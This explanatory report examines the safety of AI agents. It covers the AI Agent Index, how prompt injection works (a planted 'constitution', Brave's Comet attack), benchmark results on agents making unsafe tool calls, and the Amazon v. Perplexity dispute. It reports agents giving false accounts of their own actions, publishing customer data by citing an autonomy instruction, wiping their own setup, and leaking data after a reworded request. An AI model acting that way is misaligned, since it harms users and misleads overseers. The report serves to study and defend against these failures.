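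Salesforce, which sells Agentforce, is more explicit about what it leaves out. Its *Vulnerability/Penetration Report Summary* states that the company's test summaries contain no details of vulnerabilities or findings, only information on the tests and their scope. Salesforce refers readers to its SOC 2 report for an outside assessment of how it manages vulnerabilities. Companies have a good reason to keep the details of unfixed flaws private, since attackers could use them. An overall attack success rate would help attackers much less, and Anthropic has published such rates for Opus 4.5.

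## Why is testing the language model not enough?

Many agents without published safety tests run on a model that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google has tested at length. Staufer and colleagues argue that these model tests can falsely reassure buyers and regulators, because how safely an agent behaves depends on its planning, tools, memory and policies as well as its model. Experiments on agents mostly support this argument, but they also show that the choice of model makes a large difference.

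### How one model becomes more dangerous

The train-booking example shows how the danger can change while the model stays the same.

1. **Chat only.** If the model generates a wrong departure time, nothing happens until a person acts on it.
2. **With a browser.** The scaffold can now submit forms, so the same mistake can become a purchase. The model's input also starts to include web pages written by strangers.
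3. **With saved logins.** The agent can act as its user on any site where the user is logged in. An instruction planted on a ticket page could now lead it into the user's email.
4. **With memory.** The scaffold stores notes and adds them to the model's input in later sessions. If a planted instruction gets into the notes, it can affect bookings made weeks later.

A developer can also reduce the danger without changing the model. The developer could restrict the browser to the railway's website, set the scaffold to require consent before every payment, or put a £60 limit on the stored card. Testing the model alone does not measure the effect of any of these choices.

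### How prompt injection works

Prompt injection is possible because web pages reach the model in the same stream of text as its instructions. The scaffold can label each part of the stream, and training can make the model more likely to follow the user than the web page. But the model has no separate command channel that strangers cannot write to. Ordinary software often keeps commands separate from data, so a database, for example, can receive a customer's name without running it as a command.

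For this reason, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, call prompt injection a structural feature of such agents, which developers cannot fix as they would an ordinary bug. They gave six OpenClaw agents memory, email accounts and access to a command line, then invited 20 researchers to try to break them over two weeks. One researcher got an agent to store a link to a "constitution", a document of rules that the researcher could keep editing. The agent later shared the link with a second agent without being asked, which extended the researcher's influence to that agent too.

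Many attacks failed, however. One agent refused to pass on malicious instructions that a researcher had hidden in encoded text and in an image, and it rejected more than 14 variations on fake administrator commands. The problem is "structural" in the sense that nobody can guarantee an agent will ignore planted instructions, but better training can still make attacks succeed less often. Limits in the scaffold are important because an attacker may be able to try many times, and a limit such as a £60 cap on a card works even if an injection succeeds.

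### Who controls which part

Several companies may share control of one agent. Staufer and colleagues describe a chain of dependencies from the model's developer to the business that deploys the agent. The table shows this chain for a shop that uses HubSpot's Breeze to answer customers.

| Company | What it controls | What it may be unable to see |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, the model developer | The model's training and its tendency to refuse | The data and tools that the shop connects |
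| HubSpot, the platform | The scaffold, the templates and the choice of OpenAI model | The model's inner workings and some of the ways the shop uses the agent |
| The shop | The agent's instructions, triggers and approval settings | The model's inner workings and parts of the scaffold |
| Owners of outside tools and websites | What their tools and pages send back to the agent | The agent's instructions and its other tools |

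HubSpot's Breeze requires approval for actions by default, but an agent that starts automatically can run in the background without approval. Suppose OpenAI tests the model, HubSpot tests its templates, and a shop then connects its customer records and sets the agent to answer every incoming email. Nobody has tested that combination unless the shop has, and the shop probably has the least expertise of the three.

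Staufer and colleagues call such an agent a "joint product" and warn that there may be no company clearly responsible for it. ChatGPT Agent is simpler, because OpenAI controls both the model and the scaffold and can see how people use the product. This probably helps explain why the only agents with their own system cards come from companies that also develop models. Even OpenAI has limited control over outside tools. Of the 30 agents in the Index, 20 support the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, many of them made by other companies.

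### The same model as a chatbot and as an agent

A model that refuses a request in conversation may carry it out when it has tools. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested this with 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law. They wrote one version of each request for plain chat and two for a model with tools, such as a tool that changes a student's grade. They used fixed rules to decide whether a tool call was unsafe, for example because it asked for protected patient data or skipped a required authorisation.

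The five models refused 44% to 76% of the harmful requests in chat. When given tools and ordinary wording, they made unsafe tool calls for 10% to 52% of the requests they had refused. These were openly available models, weaker than those behind most commercial agents, and the scaffold had no memory or planning. The tool versions of the requests also named the tools to use, so the wording changed as well as the setting. Adding safety reminders to the developer's instructions lowered the rate for every model, from 25% to 3% for Google's Gemma 3 but only from 63% to 39% for Alibaba's Qwen3.

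Stronger models have the same problem. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, with simulated tools. In one case, a model replied that it had to follow data protection rules while also calling tools to fetch and export the protected data. A test of the text alone would have counted this as a refusal. The six models produced 219 such contradictions even when their instructions included safety reminders. Changing the instructions shifted the share of runs without a forbidden tool call by 21 percentage points for the most robust model and by 57 for the most sensitive. A company that writes its own instructions for an agent can therefore make it much safer or less safe than the model's published tests suggest.

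Gupta and colleagues looked for the cause inside five models. They identified a pattern of internal activity associated with refusal, and found that it was weaker in four of the models when tools were available. In all five, weaker activity predicted unsafe tool calls. But the pattern is only part of the explanation. When they restored it to its level in chat, most of the unsafe calls remained in most models, and most of those that disappeared did so because the model stopped using tools.

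*Tool Specifications Matter* (2026) reports a similar weakening. It measures how well a model's internal activity separates harmful from harmless requests, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.93 for requests in chat format and 0.83 in agent format. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) suggests that, in models that also process images, the original request becomes less prominent as tool results accumulate. Repeating the request just before the final answer restored some refusals, so changing the scaffold can help here too.

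*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) provides the best evidence against a large scaffold effect. It reports 60,112 tests of six leading models, covering bias, truthfulness, needless refusals and sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user believes. Two of the three scaffolds lowered the average safety score by only 0.8 percentage points. The third splits a question into parts for separate calls to the model. It lowered the score by 7.3 points, apparently because it dropped the multiple-choice options.

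Gringras measured written answers, though, while the studies by Gupta and by Cartagena and Teixeira measured tool calls. The results are compatible if a scaffold usually has little effect on what a model writes but can have a large effect on what it does. The effects Gringras found also differed between models, even though the averages were small. With the scaffold that splits questions, Claude Opus 4.6's score on sycophancy fell by 16.8 points while Llama 4's rose by 18.8. Gringras concludes that each configuration needs its own test.

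### The same model in different scaffolds

*V3AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) compared the actions of coding agents across five scaffolds, using 11 models and 212 risky tasks. In one task, the agent has to install a software package that secretly sends passwords to an outside server.

An agent can avoid causing harm by failing at the task. To rule this out, the researchers paired every task with a harmless version and included the task only if the agent completed the harmless version in all four attempts. They counted a task as harmful if the agent caused harm in at least one of another four attempts. Programs checked the outcomes, such as whether the passwords had reached the server.

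The table gives the share of tasks with harm for five of the models.

| Model | Mini-SWE-agent | Codex | Claude Code | OpenCode | Pi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.8% | 63.6% | Not tested | 56.5% | 57.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 65.2% | Not tested | 52.8% | 50.8% | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28.7% | Not tested | 20.9% | 23.7% | 27.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 39.6% | 43.6% | 38.0% | 36.5% | 37.0% |
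| GLM-5.3 | 28.4% | 77.0% | 42.7% | 44.2% | 45.5% |

GLM-5.3, a model from Z.ai, is the clearest example of what a model test can miss. It caused harm on 28.4% of tasks when run in Mini-SWE-agent, a very simple scaffold, and on 77.0% when run in OpenAI's Codex. It completed the harmless versions of the tasks equally often in both.

The instructions in the scaffold may be one cause. Codex includes an instruction to keep going until the request is completely resolved, and Mini-SWE-agent does not. In one Codex run, the user asked for a change that would let anyone download a company's support files without logging in. In its written reasoning, Kimi K3 noted that this would expose customer data and considered pausing. It then cited the instruction to work autonomously, and the agent published the files. In another Codex run, Kimi K3 stopped. Kimi K3's overall rate was only four points higher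 in Codex than in Mini-SWE-agent, so such instructions may affect some models much more than others.

GLM-5.3 is also an exception. For each of the other ten models, the highest and lowest rates differed by at most 15 percentage points. Differences between models were much larger. Within Claude Code, the rate ranged from 20.9% for Opus 4.8 to 95.5% for a small Qwen model. On this benchmark, choosing a safer model usually helped more than choosing a safer scaffold.

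However, all five scaffolds are coding tools with similar powers, and the researchers had switched off the permission checks in Codex and Claude Code. The comparison therefore does not test much of what Staufer and colleagues have in mind, such as which accounts an agent can reach and when it must ask for approval. The permissive settings also mean the rates do not show how the products behave with their safeguards on.

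### Tests of whole agents

Safety tests often check whether a model refuses malicious requests, but agents can also do harm when the user asks for something innocent. *OpenAgentSafety* (Vijayvargiya, Soni et al., 2025) tested agents on 356 tasks, giving them a real browser, files, a command line and simulated colleagues to message. Claude Sonnet 3.7 behaved unsafely in 30% of the tasks where the user had bad intentions, but in 86% of those where the request was harmless. In one harmless task, GPT-4o wrote a secret access key directly into a program's code because that was the easiest way to get the program working.

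Across the seven models, agents behaved unsafely in 49% to 73% of the tasks in which they reached the risky step. Browser tasks had some of the highest rates, at 59% to 75%. All of these models are now old, so the figures are weak evidence about current products. They may also have been too low at the time, because a language model did the grading. When people reviewed 100 of GPT-4o's runs, they judged 72% unsafe, compared with 36% for the automatic grader.

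The Singapore and Korea AI safety institutes tested agents without any attackers. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, June 2026) reported on 12 ordinary office, customer service and personal tasks. In one, the agent had to schedule a meeting with another company and send everyone a summary of their previous meeting. The notes also mentioned that the agent's own company was considering suing the other company. A safe agent would send that part only to colleagues.

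The two institutes agreed on the tasks and the main features of the scaffold, but each built its own test environment. They ran three unnamed models ten times on each task in each environment, for a total of 720 runs. They wrote 5 to 15 yes-or-no criteria for each task, some about whether the agent did the work correctly and others about how it handled data. A fourth model simulated the user and graded the runs. On a sample of runs, its grades matched those of human graders on 99.3% of the criteria in Singapore's environment and 95.6% in Korea's.

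The next table combines the results for all 12 tasks. It excludes runs that hit the step or message limit, and the safety results also exclude runs that never reached a risky step.

| Model | Fully safe, Singapore | Fully safe, Korea | Fully correct and safe, Singapore | Fully correct and safe, Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 49% | 19% | 18% |
| B | 81% | 77% | 48% | 33% |
| C | 46% | 43% | 21% | 23% |

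Even the best model did everything right in fewer than half of its runs. Most failures were partial, as agents met at least 80% of the safety criteria on average. But one leaked password can be serious even if the agent handles everything else well.

Agents often did a task well but handled data unsafely. In one task, a customer asks about a late laptop and presses for details of the supplier, which the agent must not reveal. In Singapore's environment, models A and C would have received full marks on a test of capability alone, because they met every correctness criterion in every run, but they also broke at least one safety criterion each time.

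Agents also gave false accounts of their actions. One told a customer that the company had classified them as a critical risk, then reported that it had not disclosed the classification. Another claimed to see a payment confirmation that had never appeared and added the unconfirmed flights to a calendar. Testers therefore have to check the actual emails, files and payments.

Baek and colleagues stress that scores varied between the two environments. Judging by the combined figures, the variation seems to have been mainly in whether agents completed the work. Safety results were similar in both environments, and model B was the safest in each. This is encouraging for anyone comparing models, at least when the scaffolds are similar.

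In the experiment by Shapira and colleagues, some failures came directly from how the researchers had set up the agents. A researcher pressed an agent that belonged to someone else to delete an email. The agent had no tool for deleting emails, so it wiped its local email setup. This cut it off from its mailbox, and its owner had to reinstall the software. The email was still on the provider's server. An email deletion tool and a rule about whose orders to follow might have prevented this without any change to the model.

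Another agent refused to give out a Social Security number from an email. When the researcher asked for the contents of the emails instead, the agent disclosed the number and bank details. It would have passed a test that asked only for the number. The study looked for weaknesses in agents with few restrictions, so it shows that such failures can happen but not how often they do.

### What an agent-specific evaluation looks like

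An evaluation of the train-booking agent would use the same browser, logins and approval settings as the finished product. The testers might ask the agent to book several hundred journeys on copies of real ticket sites. Some pages would reload after payment, and others would contain planted instructions. The testers would then count duplicate payments, tickets over £60 and messages to strangers. They would also include ordinary bookings, because otherwise an agent that never buys a ticket would get a perfect safety score.

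OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT Agent, published in July 2025, was an early report on a single agent product. The agent works on a virtual computer hosted by OpenAI, has limited network access from its command line, and asks the user for approval before sensitive steps such as checkout. The card covers some topics that are also common in reports on models, such as bias and false statements. Its prompt injection tests are more relevant to the product itself, because the results can depend on what the agent reads and when it asks for approval.

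Later in 2025, Anthropic included agent tests in its card for the model Claude Opus 4.5. The attack rates given earlier differed so much between settings that a buyer could not use any single figure for Opus 4.5 to judge how vulnerable their own agent is.

### The case for testing models

Testing models is still an efficient way to make agents safer. Almost all the agents in the Index from outside China depend on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, so evaluators can concentrate on a handful of models, as Staufer and colleagues acknowledge, and one improvement can reach many products. In the tests by Feng, Xiong and colleagues, the share of tasks on which the agent caused harm was 27 to 37 percentage points lower with Claude Opus 4.8 than with Opus 4.6 in every scaffold they tried. The improvement was greatest for attacks hidden in files, search results and other material that the agent reads,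 so a better model can also reduce prompt injection.

Model tests are especially useful for dangers that depend mainly on knowledge. If a model cannot help someone make a biological weapon, there is little reason to repeat that test for every customer service agent built on it. Model tests are much less useful for assessing harm that depends on what an agent can access. A model's developer cannot test whether a shop has connected the wrong database or switched off approvals. Even Opus 4.8 caused harm on about a fifth of the tasks in its best scaffold, so agents built on safer models still need limits on what they can do.

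The dependence on three families also creates shared points of failure. If one provider has an outage, raises its prices or releases an update that makes a model less safe, many agents are affected at once. HubSpot's agents run only on OpenAI models, so an update that made those models more likely to obey planted instructions could make the agents more vulnerable even if HubSpot changed nothing. Nine of the 30 agents let customers choose between model providers, which reduces this dependence but also means that a safety test done with one model may not apply to the one the customer picks.

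Repeating a test after such a change need not take long. The V3AST-Bench experiments took about 4,763 hours of running time for 51 combinations of model and scaffold, or roughly 93 hours each, and many runs can happen at once. Writing realistic tasks and reliable checks is probably harder, but a company can reuse them whenever the model, tools or permissions change.

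## Can people stop an agent, or tell that it is one?

Tests before release can make harmful mistakes rarer, but even the best agents in the experiments above still made some. It therefore matters whether users can see what an agent is doing and stop it, and whether the customers and websites it deals with can tell that it is an agent. The 2025 AI Agent Index covers both points, but its counts again include only what developers have published.

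### Watching and stopping an agent

Chat agents generally give users the most chances to step in, but the number can vary within a single chat window. Staufer and colleagues put ordinary chat at L1 and "deep research" modes at L3 to L5. They also warn that users of ChatGPT Agent may not anticipate which requests will lead to real actions on the web.

Enterprise agents often run with much less supervision than they had during setup. The 2025 AI Agent Index lists six products whose agents can run with no human involvement during the task: Glean, Gemini Enterprise, watsonx, Copilot Studio, n8n and OpenAI's AgentKit. For example, an employee may set up a refund agent and then have no part in the refunds it makes.

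The table shows how many of the 30 agents have each kind of control or record.

| Control or record | Agents |
|---|---|
| Documented way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| No documented way to stop it, although it runs autonomously | 4 |
| Detailed record of actions, with the model's written reasoning | 10 |
| Summary of the reasoning, without a detailed record of tool use | 6 |
| "Watch mode" for following critical actions live | 5 |
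| No usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user reaches a limit | 12 |

Developers mostly require approval for actions they consider risky. Three agents that work in a programmer's terminal ask before they edit files or run commands. Four browser agents ask only at high-risk steps such as logging in or paying. If the train-booking agent worked like the browser agents and chose the wrong Friday, it would first ask its user about the booking at the payment page. The user could still prevent the purchase by noticing the wrong date before approving it. But the agent might already have sent a mistaken message to the railway's help desk, since it would not have asked for approval to send one.

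A detailed record of an agent's actions is more useful than a summary of its reasoning for finding out what went wrong. In tests by the Singapore and Korean safety institutes, agents sometimes gave false accounts of their own actions, so the model's own summary could repeat the error. For many enterprise agents, Staufer and colleagues could not tell from public information whether customers can monitor individual runs.

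The four agents without a documented way to stop them are Alibaba's Mobile-Agent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n. IBM has objected to its entry. The missing documentation probably matters less for Mobile-Agent and n8n, whose developers publish the code of the agent framework, because anyone who runs the software on their own computer can close the program. A HubSpot customer depends on the controls that HubSpot provides. Some enterprise platforms only let a customer stop all agents at once or withdraw an agent from use. A business with one faulty refund agent might then hesitate to act, because it would also have to stop the ones that work.

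According to the AI Agent Index, Comet tints the browser window while its agent is working, lists the agent's actions in a sidebar and lets the user pause or stop it at any time. But the user has hardly any opportunity to give feedback or take over while it works. Someone who sees the agent comparing the wrong trains can stop it and start again with a better request, but can't easily correct it along the way.

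A stop button prevents only actions the agent has not yet taken. It cannot unsend an email, and it is little help if the agent starts automatically at night when nobody is watching. Limits set in advance, such as the £60 cap on the card, still work then.

### Telling people that they are dealing with AI

For 21 of the 30 agents, Staufer and colleagues found no documentation that the agent discloses by default that it is AI, either to its users or to other people it deals with. Disclosure matters more to the other people, because somebody who installs an agent already knows what it is. A buyer who receives an email from a company's sales agent may assume that a person wrote it.

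Companies that sell enterprise platforms generally leave disclosure to the business that deploys the agent. That business may not realise it should tell people they are dealing with an agent, or may prefer not to because customers might respond less warmly to software. The law may also require the business to tell them, and the platform's default settings may not be enough to comply.

Three agents support watermarks for the media they generate. Google's SynthID, for example, hides a signal in an image, while the C2PA standard attaches a record of where a file came from. These marks can show that AI made a picture but not that it took an action, such as booking a hotel room.

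### One visit to a shop's website

Websites have their own ways of identifying visitors. Suppose the traveller to York also needs a suitcase and asks an agent to buy one from an online shop that would prefer AI agents not to use its checkout.

The shop can state this wish in robots.txt, a plain text file at a standard address on its site. The file names automated visitors and lists the pages each should leave alone. Site owners developed the practice for crawlers, programs that collect content from page to page, often for a search engine. PPC Land's *Amazon demands Perplexity stop AI shopping in Comet browser dispute* reports that in August 2025, for instance, Amazon added restrictions on bots from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. The file is only a request and does not block anyone. The shop's records may show that a visitor opened it, but the file does not help the shop verify who the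 visitor is.

The developers of six agents in the Index say that their crawlers respect robots.txt. Those statements do not necessarily cover an agent shopping for a user. For 16 agents, Staufer and colleagues found no clear statement about robots.txt, CAPTCHAs (the puzzles that sites use to keep bots out) or how the agent gets access to web pages. The company behind Browser Use advertises that its agent can get past anti-bot systems and browse "like a human".

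When the agent requests the suitcase page, it sends a User-Agent string, a line of text that names the browser or bot. The shop cannot rely on this line alone, because whoever writes the software can put anything there. The shop also has to check the internet address the request came from. Seven agents have stable User-Agent strings and published address ranges. If the request names one of these agents and comes from an address on its developer's list, the shop can be fairly confident about which agent is visiting.

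Six other agents use strings that resemble Chrome's and connect from the user's own computer or from a residential address, so they look like ordinary customers to a shop. The shop can verify the password and the payment card, but these belong to the real customer and do not show whether a person or a program is clicking. It can also look for signs such as unusually fast or regular clicks, but this may block some human customers.

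A user-agent string that resembles Chrome's is weak evidence of deception on its own. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity* explains that some sites switch off features for browsers they don't recognise, so makers of new browsers copy the strings of established ones. Even Chrome's own string includes "Mozilla" and "Safari". The practice is harder to excuse after a site has asked the developer to identify its agent.

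ChatGPT Agent is the only agent in the Index that signs its requests. It uses HTTP Message Signatures, an internet standard published as RFC 9421. For the suitcase, this works as follows:

1. OpenAI creates a pair of matching keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key.
2. When the agent requests the suitcase page, OpenAI's software uses the private key to compute a signature from parts of the request, such as the shop's web address. It attaches the signature to the request.
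3. The shop's server looks up the public key and checks whether the signature matches both the key and the request.
4. If they match, the request came from someone who holds OpenAI's private key, and nobody changed the signed parts on the way.

Another program could copy ChatGPT Agent's User-Agent string but could not produce a valid signature without the private key. The shop could also keep the signed request in case of a dispute about where an order came from. Staufer and colleagues argue that proving what an agent did is much harder without signatures.

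The signature does not show that the traveller agreed to buy this particular suitcase. If text hidden in a product description tricked the agent into ordering ten of them, the requests would still carry valid signatures. A shop that accepts signed requests would also need other checks against fraud and mistakes.

### Must a user's agent obey rules written for crawlers?

Perplexity argues that AI assistants "work just like a human assistant" when they fetch content for someone, so they should not have to obey robots.txt. An assistant opens a few pages because one person asked, unlike a crawler, which may copy thousands for its owner's purposes. By Perplexity's reasoning, a traveller who may look at suitcases in a shop may also send someone to look for her. After Amazon objected to Comet, Perplexity accused Amazon of not believing in customers' "right to hire labor", Customer Experience Dive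 reported.

Educated Guesswork defends a similar view by pointing to how the web has long worked. People already use browsers to block advertisements or translate pages, whether or not the site's owner likes it. The design principles of the W3C, which develops web standards, put users' needs first when interests conflict. An agent could likewise ignore sponsored products and rank the suitcases by the traveller's preferences instead of the shop's.

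Site owners reply that an agent needs their permission as well as the customer's. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) quotes an Amazon spokesperson who compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which Amazon thinks should operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison is imperfect because a delivery app is a business with its own listings, while Comet visits the shop through the customer's browser and account.

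Amazon also makes a security argument based on prompt injection. For example, a seller could hide instructions for an agent in a product photo. Brave demonstrated an attack in which a user asked Comet to summarise a Reddit page, and instructions planted on the page led Comet to give the attacker access to the user's Perplexity account and Gmail messages.

Educated Guesswork accepts that a hijacked agent could buy goods or post fake reviews on Amazon, but doubts that this alone explains Amazon's objections. Ordinary browsers have security flaws too, and criminals have easier ways to defraud Amazon's customers, such as using stolen card details. Perplexity says Amazon wants to protect its advertising, since an agent may ignore sponsored products. Amazon disputes this and says Comet gives customers a worse shopping experience. Whichever is right, Amazon has a commercial interest, because it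 has its own shopping chatbot, Rufus, and has tested a feature called "Buy For Me" that buys goods from other companies' websites.

Perplexity's comparison with a human assistant is most convincing for a single visit that a user has requested. However, a site can only treat these visits differently from crawling if it can tell them apart. Perplexity publishes separate User-Agent strings for its crawler and for user-requested visits. But Cloudflare, a company that protects websites, reported in 2025 that Perplexity also used undeclared crawlers with generic identities to get around blocks. Site owners have good reason to distrust any traffic that might come from a company that disguises its crawlers.

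### Amazon v. Perplexity

This dispute reached court after months of disagreement over identification. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that it did not authorise the company's AI products to use its store, according to *Tool or Intruder* (2026), a summary of the case by the law firm Ropes & Gray. Perplexity declined to use a User-Agent string that would have let Amazon recognise and block Comet's assistant. On 31 October 2025, in its *Demand to Cease and Desist* (2025), Amazon told Perplexity to stop "disguising Comet as a Google Chrome browser" and to identify its agents.

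Amazon sued on 4 November 2025 in the federal court in San Francisco under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. Its complaint called Comet's visits a trespass that "involves code rather than a lockpick" (quoted in Insurance Journal, 2025). The federal law allows a company to sue someone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, obtains information and causes a loss of at least $5,000 within a year.

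In March 2026, the district court ordered Perplexity to keep Comet's assistant off Amazon's store while the case continued. According to FindLaw, the court found that Perplexity probably broke the law by entering password-protected accounts with the users' permission but without Amazon's. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western United States, paused the order before it took effect (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026).

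An earlier Ninth Circuit ruling, *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), had seemed to help Amazon. The court held that a website may shut out another company even if users have shared their passwords with that company. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) notes that, under this ruling, continuing to access a site after a formal demand to stop counts as unauthorised access.

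On 4 August 2026, however, three Ninth Circuit judges cancelled the order against Perplexity. Their answer to who "accesses" Amazon's computers when Comet goes shopping depended on how the data travels. The browser on the user's own computer requests pages from Amazon. The assistant takes screenshots and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to navigate. *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which the digital rights group filed with Mozilla and others in support of Perplexity, describes this arrangement. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) explains how the judges used it.

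The judges concluded that the user accesses Amazon, using the assistant as a tool. The law applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person or company, and Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly. In *Power Ventures*, by contrast, the court assumed that the company had accessed Facebook's computers and focused on whether it was authorised to do so. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary users criminally liable for shopping with an AI browser.

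The Ninth Circuit kept its ruling narrow, writing, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The court left open whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds for what its assistant does. It said in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users.

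This reasoning places much of the responsibility on the user, who may have had little control. A Comet user starts the task and can stop it, but usually does not approve each step. In comments on McCarthy's post, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against users. He sees a difficult trade-off, because people might break the law unknowingly if sites could enforce any rule against agents, but site owners need some legal way to keep out hostile visitors.

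The ruling may also favour agents that are harder to identify. Comet's requests come from the user's computer, which was central to Perplexity's success in court. ChatGPT Agent, the only agent in the Index that signs its requests, works in a virtual browser that OpenAI hosts, so its requests reach the shop from OpenAI's systems. Ropes & Gray warn that a court might decide differently about an agent that communicates directly with another company's servers. ChatGPT Agent could therefore have weaker protection under this ruling than Comet, although no court has yet decided that.

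Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, but on 10 September the court left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case went back to the district court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relied more on contract law. Amazon also accused Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. The accusation could matter a lot if it concerns how Comet's requests reach Amazon, because the August ruling depended on that.

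### Would signed requests settle the dispute?

Signed requests would let a shop tell one company's agent from another's, though they would not settle which agents it must admit. They would also make agents easier to block, so a developer that expects a shop to block its agent has little reason to sign. This may help explain why Staufer and colleagues found only one agent that signs its requests.

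Signing requests is also technically harder for a browser that runs on the user's computer. ChatGPT Agent runs on OpenAI's servers, so OpenAI can keep the private key there. A browser on the user's computer would have to store a key on that computer, where someone could copy it, or have the developer's servers sign each request. The second option is more complicated but should be possible for a browser like Comet, which already exchanges data with Perplexity's servers during a task.

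The count of one covers only the 30 agents in the Index, as they were at the end of 2025, and other agents may also sign. Lack of identification was still causing disputes in September 2026, when Amazon blocked Muse, a new assistant from Meta. According to Constantin, Amazon says that Muse does not identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had said at Muse's launch that it cannot see people's passwords or payment methods, and Meta declined Amazon's request to remove its store from Muse. Amazon blocked Muse anyway, so large companies can sometimes recognise an agent without its developer's help, though a small shop would probably find this harder.

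Permission files written for agents could give site owners more choice than robots.txt does. The suitcase shop might let agents search and compare products but require the customer to confirm before payment. Staufer and colleagues suggest a related approach, in which sites keep lists of approved agents and use cryptographic authentication to check who is visiting. They do not report how many agents support permission files. Agents could ignore such a file, as they can robots.txt, but if agents signed their requests, the shop could see whose agent had broken the rules and withdraw its access.

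Developers would have more reason to sign if signing got their agents into sites that would otherwise block them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors in October 2025 that the company was "having conversations" with possible partners that make outside agents. If large shops admit agents mainly through such agreements, well-known developers will get access more easily than small ones whose agents identify themselves just as clearly.

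## How reliable are the findings?

The findings on safety tests and on stopping and identifying agents all come from public documents, so a missed or misread page could distort any of them. Three companies responded publicly to the Index. Perplexity told ZDNET, a technology news site, that the report "contains significant factual inaccuracies". IBM said the statements about its product were inaccurate and pointed to its documentation, and OpenAI described its own testing.

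### Perplexity's objections

Perplexity complained in particular that the researchers had listed its dispute with Amazon over Comet as a safety incident, when it was a contract dispute. Perplexity had a good case for removing the entry, because whether Comet may shop on Amazon is a question of website access, and the Index has separate fields for how agents identify themselves and behave online. But "contract dispute" was also inaccurate, since Amazon had sued under a law against hacking.

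By May 2026, the researchers had removed the Amazon dispute from Comet's incidents in the AI Agent Index, but kept the hidden interface and the prompt injection flaw that Brave found. The correction did not change the counts, because Comet still had four filled safety fields and at least one known incident.

The corrected entry's list of incidents also omits an attack that reflects badly on Perplexity. The security company LayerX reported that a specially written web address could extract data from services connected to Comet, and Staufer and colleagues cite this attack in their case study of the browser.

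Perplexity's broader charge has some basis. In the case study, Staufer and colleagues write that Comet "proceeds autonomously once initiated", unlike ChatGPT Agent, which asks for approval before sensitive steps. The annotator who tried Comet noted only that they had never seen it ask for approval. The paper's reference list also places Amazon's complaint in a federal court in Washington state, but Amazon filed it in San Francisco.

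Perplexity could also question how the researchers applied their rules on evidence. Comet uses BrowseSafe, a defence against prompt injection that Perplexity has described in a research paper. The researchers did not count that paper as an evaluation of Comet, but they did count parts of a model's system card for Claude Code. They can defend the difference because the card has a section on the misuse of Claude Code itself. Under a looser rule, Comet might have had five filled fields instead of four, and the number of agents without results from internal safety tests might have been 24 instead of 25.

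### IBM's objections

IBM's complaint was about watsonx Orchestrate. In July 2026 the product's entry in the AI Agent Index still contained the remark "Doesn't seem to be an option to stop agent after it starts running". The annotator had also written that it was unclear whether IBM offered usage monitoring, but that it probably did through Watson, its family of AI products.

IBM's *Now GA* does document monitoring. It announces a dashboard that tracks agents' success rates and costs while they run, and lets the people who built an agent examine exactly what happened in one exchange with a user. The Index entry could still have been right about the public record on 31 December 2025 if IBM released the feature after that date. Monitoring also doesn't settle whether a user can stop an agent. A dashboard might reveal that a refund agent is paying out the wrong amounts, but somebody would still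 need a way to halt it.

The entry's finding that watsonx Orchestrate has no documented compliance with outside standards also looks doubtful. The researchers found such documentation for 20 of the 21 agents from American companies, so IBM's must be the exception. IBM has sold software to large businesses for decades, and those customers routinely ask for security audits, so the researchers may well have missed a document.

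If IBM is right about stopping, monitoring and compliance, the number of autonomous agents with no documented way to stop them would fall from four to three, and the number with no documented compliance would fall from five to four. IBM's watsonx Orchestrate would still have only two of the eight safety fields filled, because none of those fields covers these topics.

### OpenAI's testing

OpenAI's reply is easier to reconcile with the Index, which already credits ChatGPT Agent with extensive testing. But the entry is incomplete because, under third-party testing, it names only SecureBio, which tested for biological risks. OpenAI says that in May 2025 the UK government's AI Security Institute also began red-teaming OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, including those in ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI describes this as an ongoing collaboration not tied to any one product launch, so someone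 relying on the launch documents could easily miss it. Adding the institute would make the entry more useful but wouldn't change any totals, because the field was already filled.

The timing of an announcement can also affect an entry. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker that looks for ways to hijack the browser agent, so that OpenAI can fix weaknesses before criminals exploit them. The attacker is trained by reinforcement learning (a form of trial and error with rewards). OpenAI published the post on 22 December 2025, ten days after the researchers had sent companies their draft entries and nine days before the cutoff. If OpenAI had published it in January, the work would have been too late for the 2025 edition.

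### What changed between the two versions

Staufer and colleagues revised many of their entries between February and May 2026. The table compares the main counts.

| Count | First version | Revised version |
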